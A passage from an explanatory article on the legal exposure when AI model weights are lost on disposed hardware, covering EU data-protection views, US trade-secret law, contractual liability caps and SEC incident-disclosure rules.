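Most of these rules would not cover a lost drive that held model weights and no personal data. But the weights themselves may contain personal data, since models can memorize parts of their training text. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators should judge each case. Hamburg's data-protection authority had argued earlier that year that large language models don't store personal data. Under the Board's view, losing a drive of weights could sometimes be a reportable breach.

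Trade-secret law is the owner's main remedy against a thief. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, weights qualify as trade secrets if they are valuable because others don't have them and the owner took reasonable measures to keep them secret. The owner can sue whoever took them, and anyone who acquires them knowing, or having reason to know, that they were obtained improperly. A court can order the person to stop using the weights and award damages, or up to three times the damages if the theft was willful and malicious. EU countries have comparable laws.

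These laws would help less after a careless disposal. Someone who unknowingly buys a used drive hasn't stolen anything, though the owner has a stronger case if it warns the buyer before the buyer uses the weights. A defendant could also argue that the owner never took reasonable measures, and facts like Morgan Stanley's would support that argument. Trade-secret law only lets the owner sue others and doesn't penalize it for losing its own secret.

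Contracts matter most when one company loses another's weights, as when a cloud provider mishandles a developer's drives. Many contracts limit what the provider has to pay:

largest possible recovery = the lower of the loss and the contract's limit

Suppose a developer pays a provider $50 million a year, the contract limits liability to one year's fees, and the lost model cost $200 million to train. The developer could recover at most a quarter of the training cost. Contracts sometimes set a higher limit for data breaches, but losing a drive of model weights doesn't qualify if the contract defines a breach as exposure of personal information. The developer should have the contract name weights explicitly and ask for a separate limit based on the model's value.

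Securities law can require a public company to disclose the loss. Since 2023 the SEC has required companies listed in the United States to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The U.S. Attorney General can delay the report if it would endanger national security or public safety. The rule covers unauthorized events on a company's information systems that put the information in them at risk. A stolen server probably fits this definition, but it is less clear whether a drive does if a vendor sold it after the company had written it off. Investors could also sue if the company had knowingly made a false claim that it destroyed every drive. A developer with no publicly traded securities usually has no duty to report under the SEC rule.

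None of the penalties described above was for losing model weights, and it isn't clear that any authority has yet imposed one for weights lost through hardware. Some AI-specific laws now require developers to protect weights, but regulators can't penalize a loss they don't know about. The buyers who exposed Morgan Stanley, Affinity and the Brighton trust recognized what they had found because it included people's names and account or medical details. A buyer who found several terabytes of numbers on a drive might not recognize them as model weights and might format the drive without reporting it.
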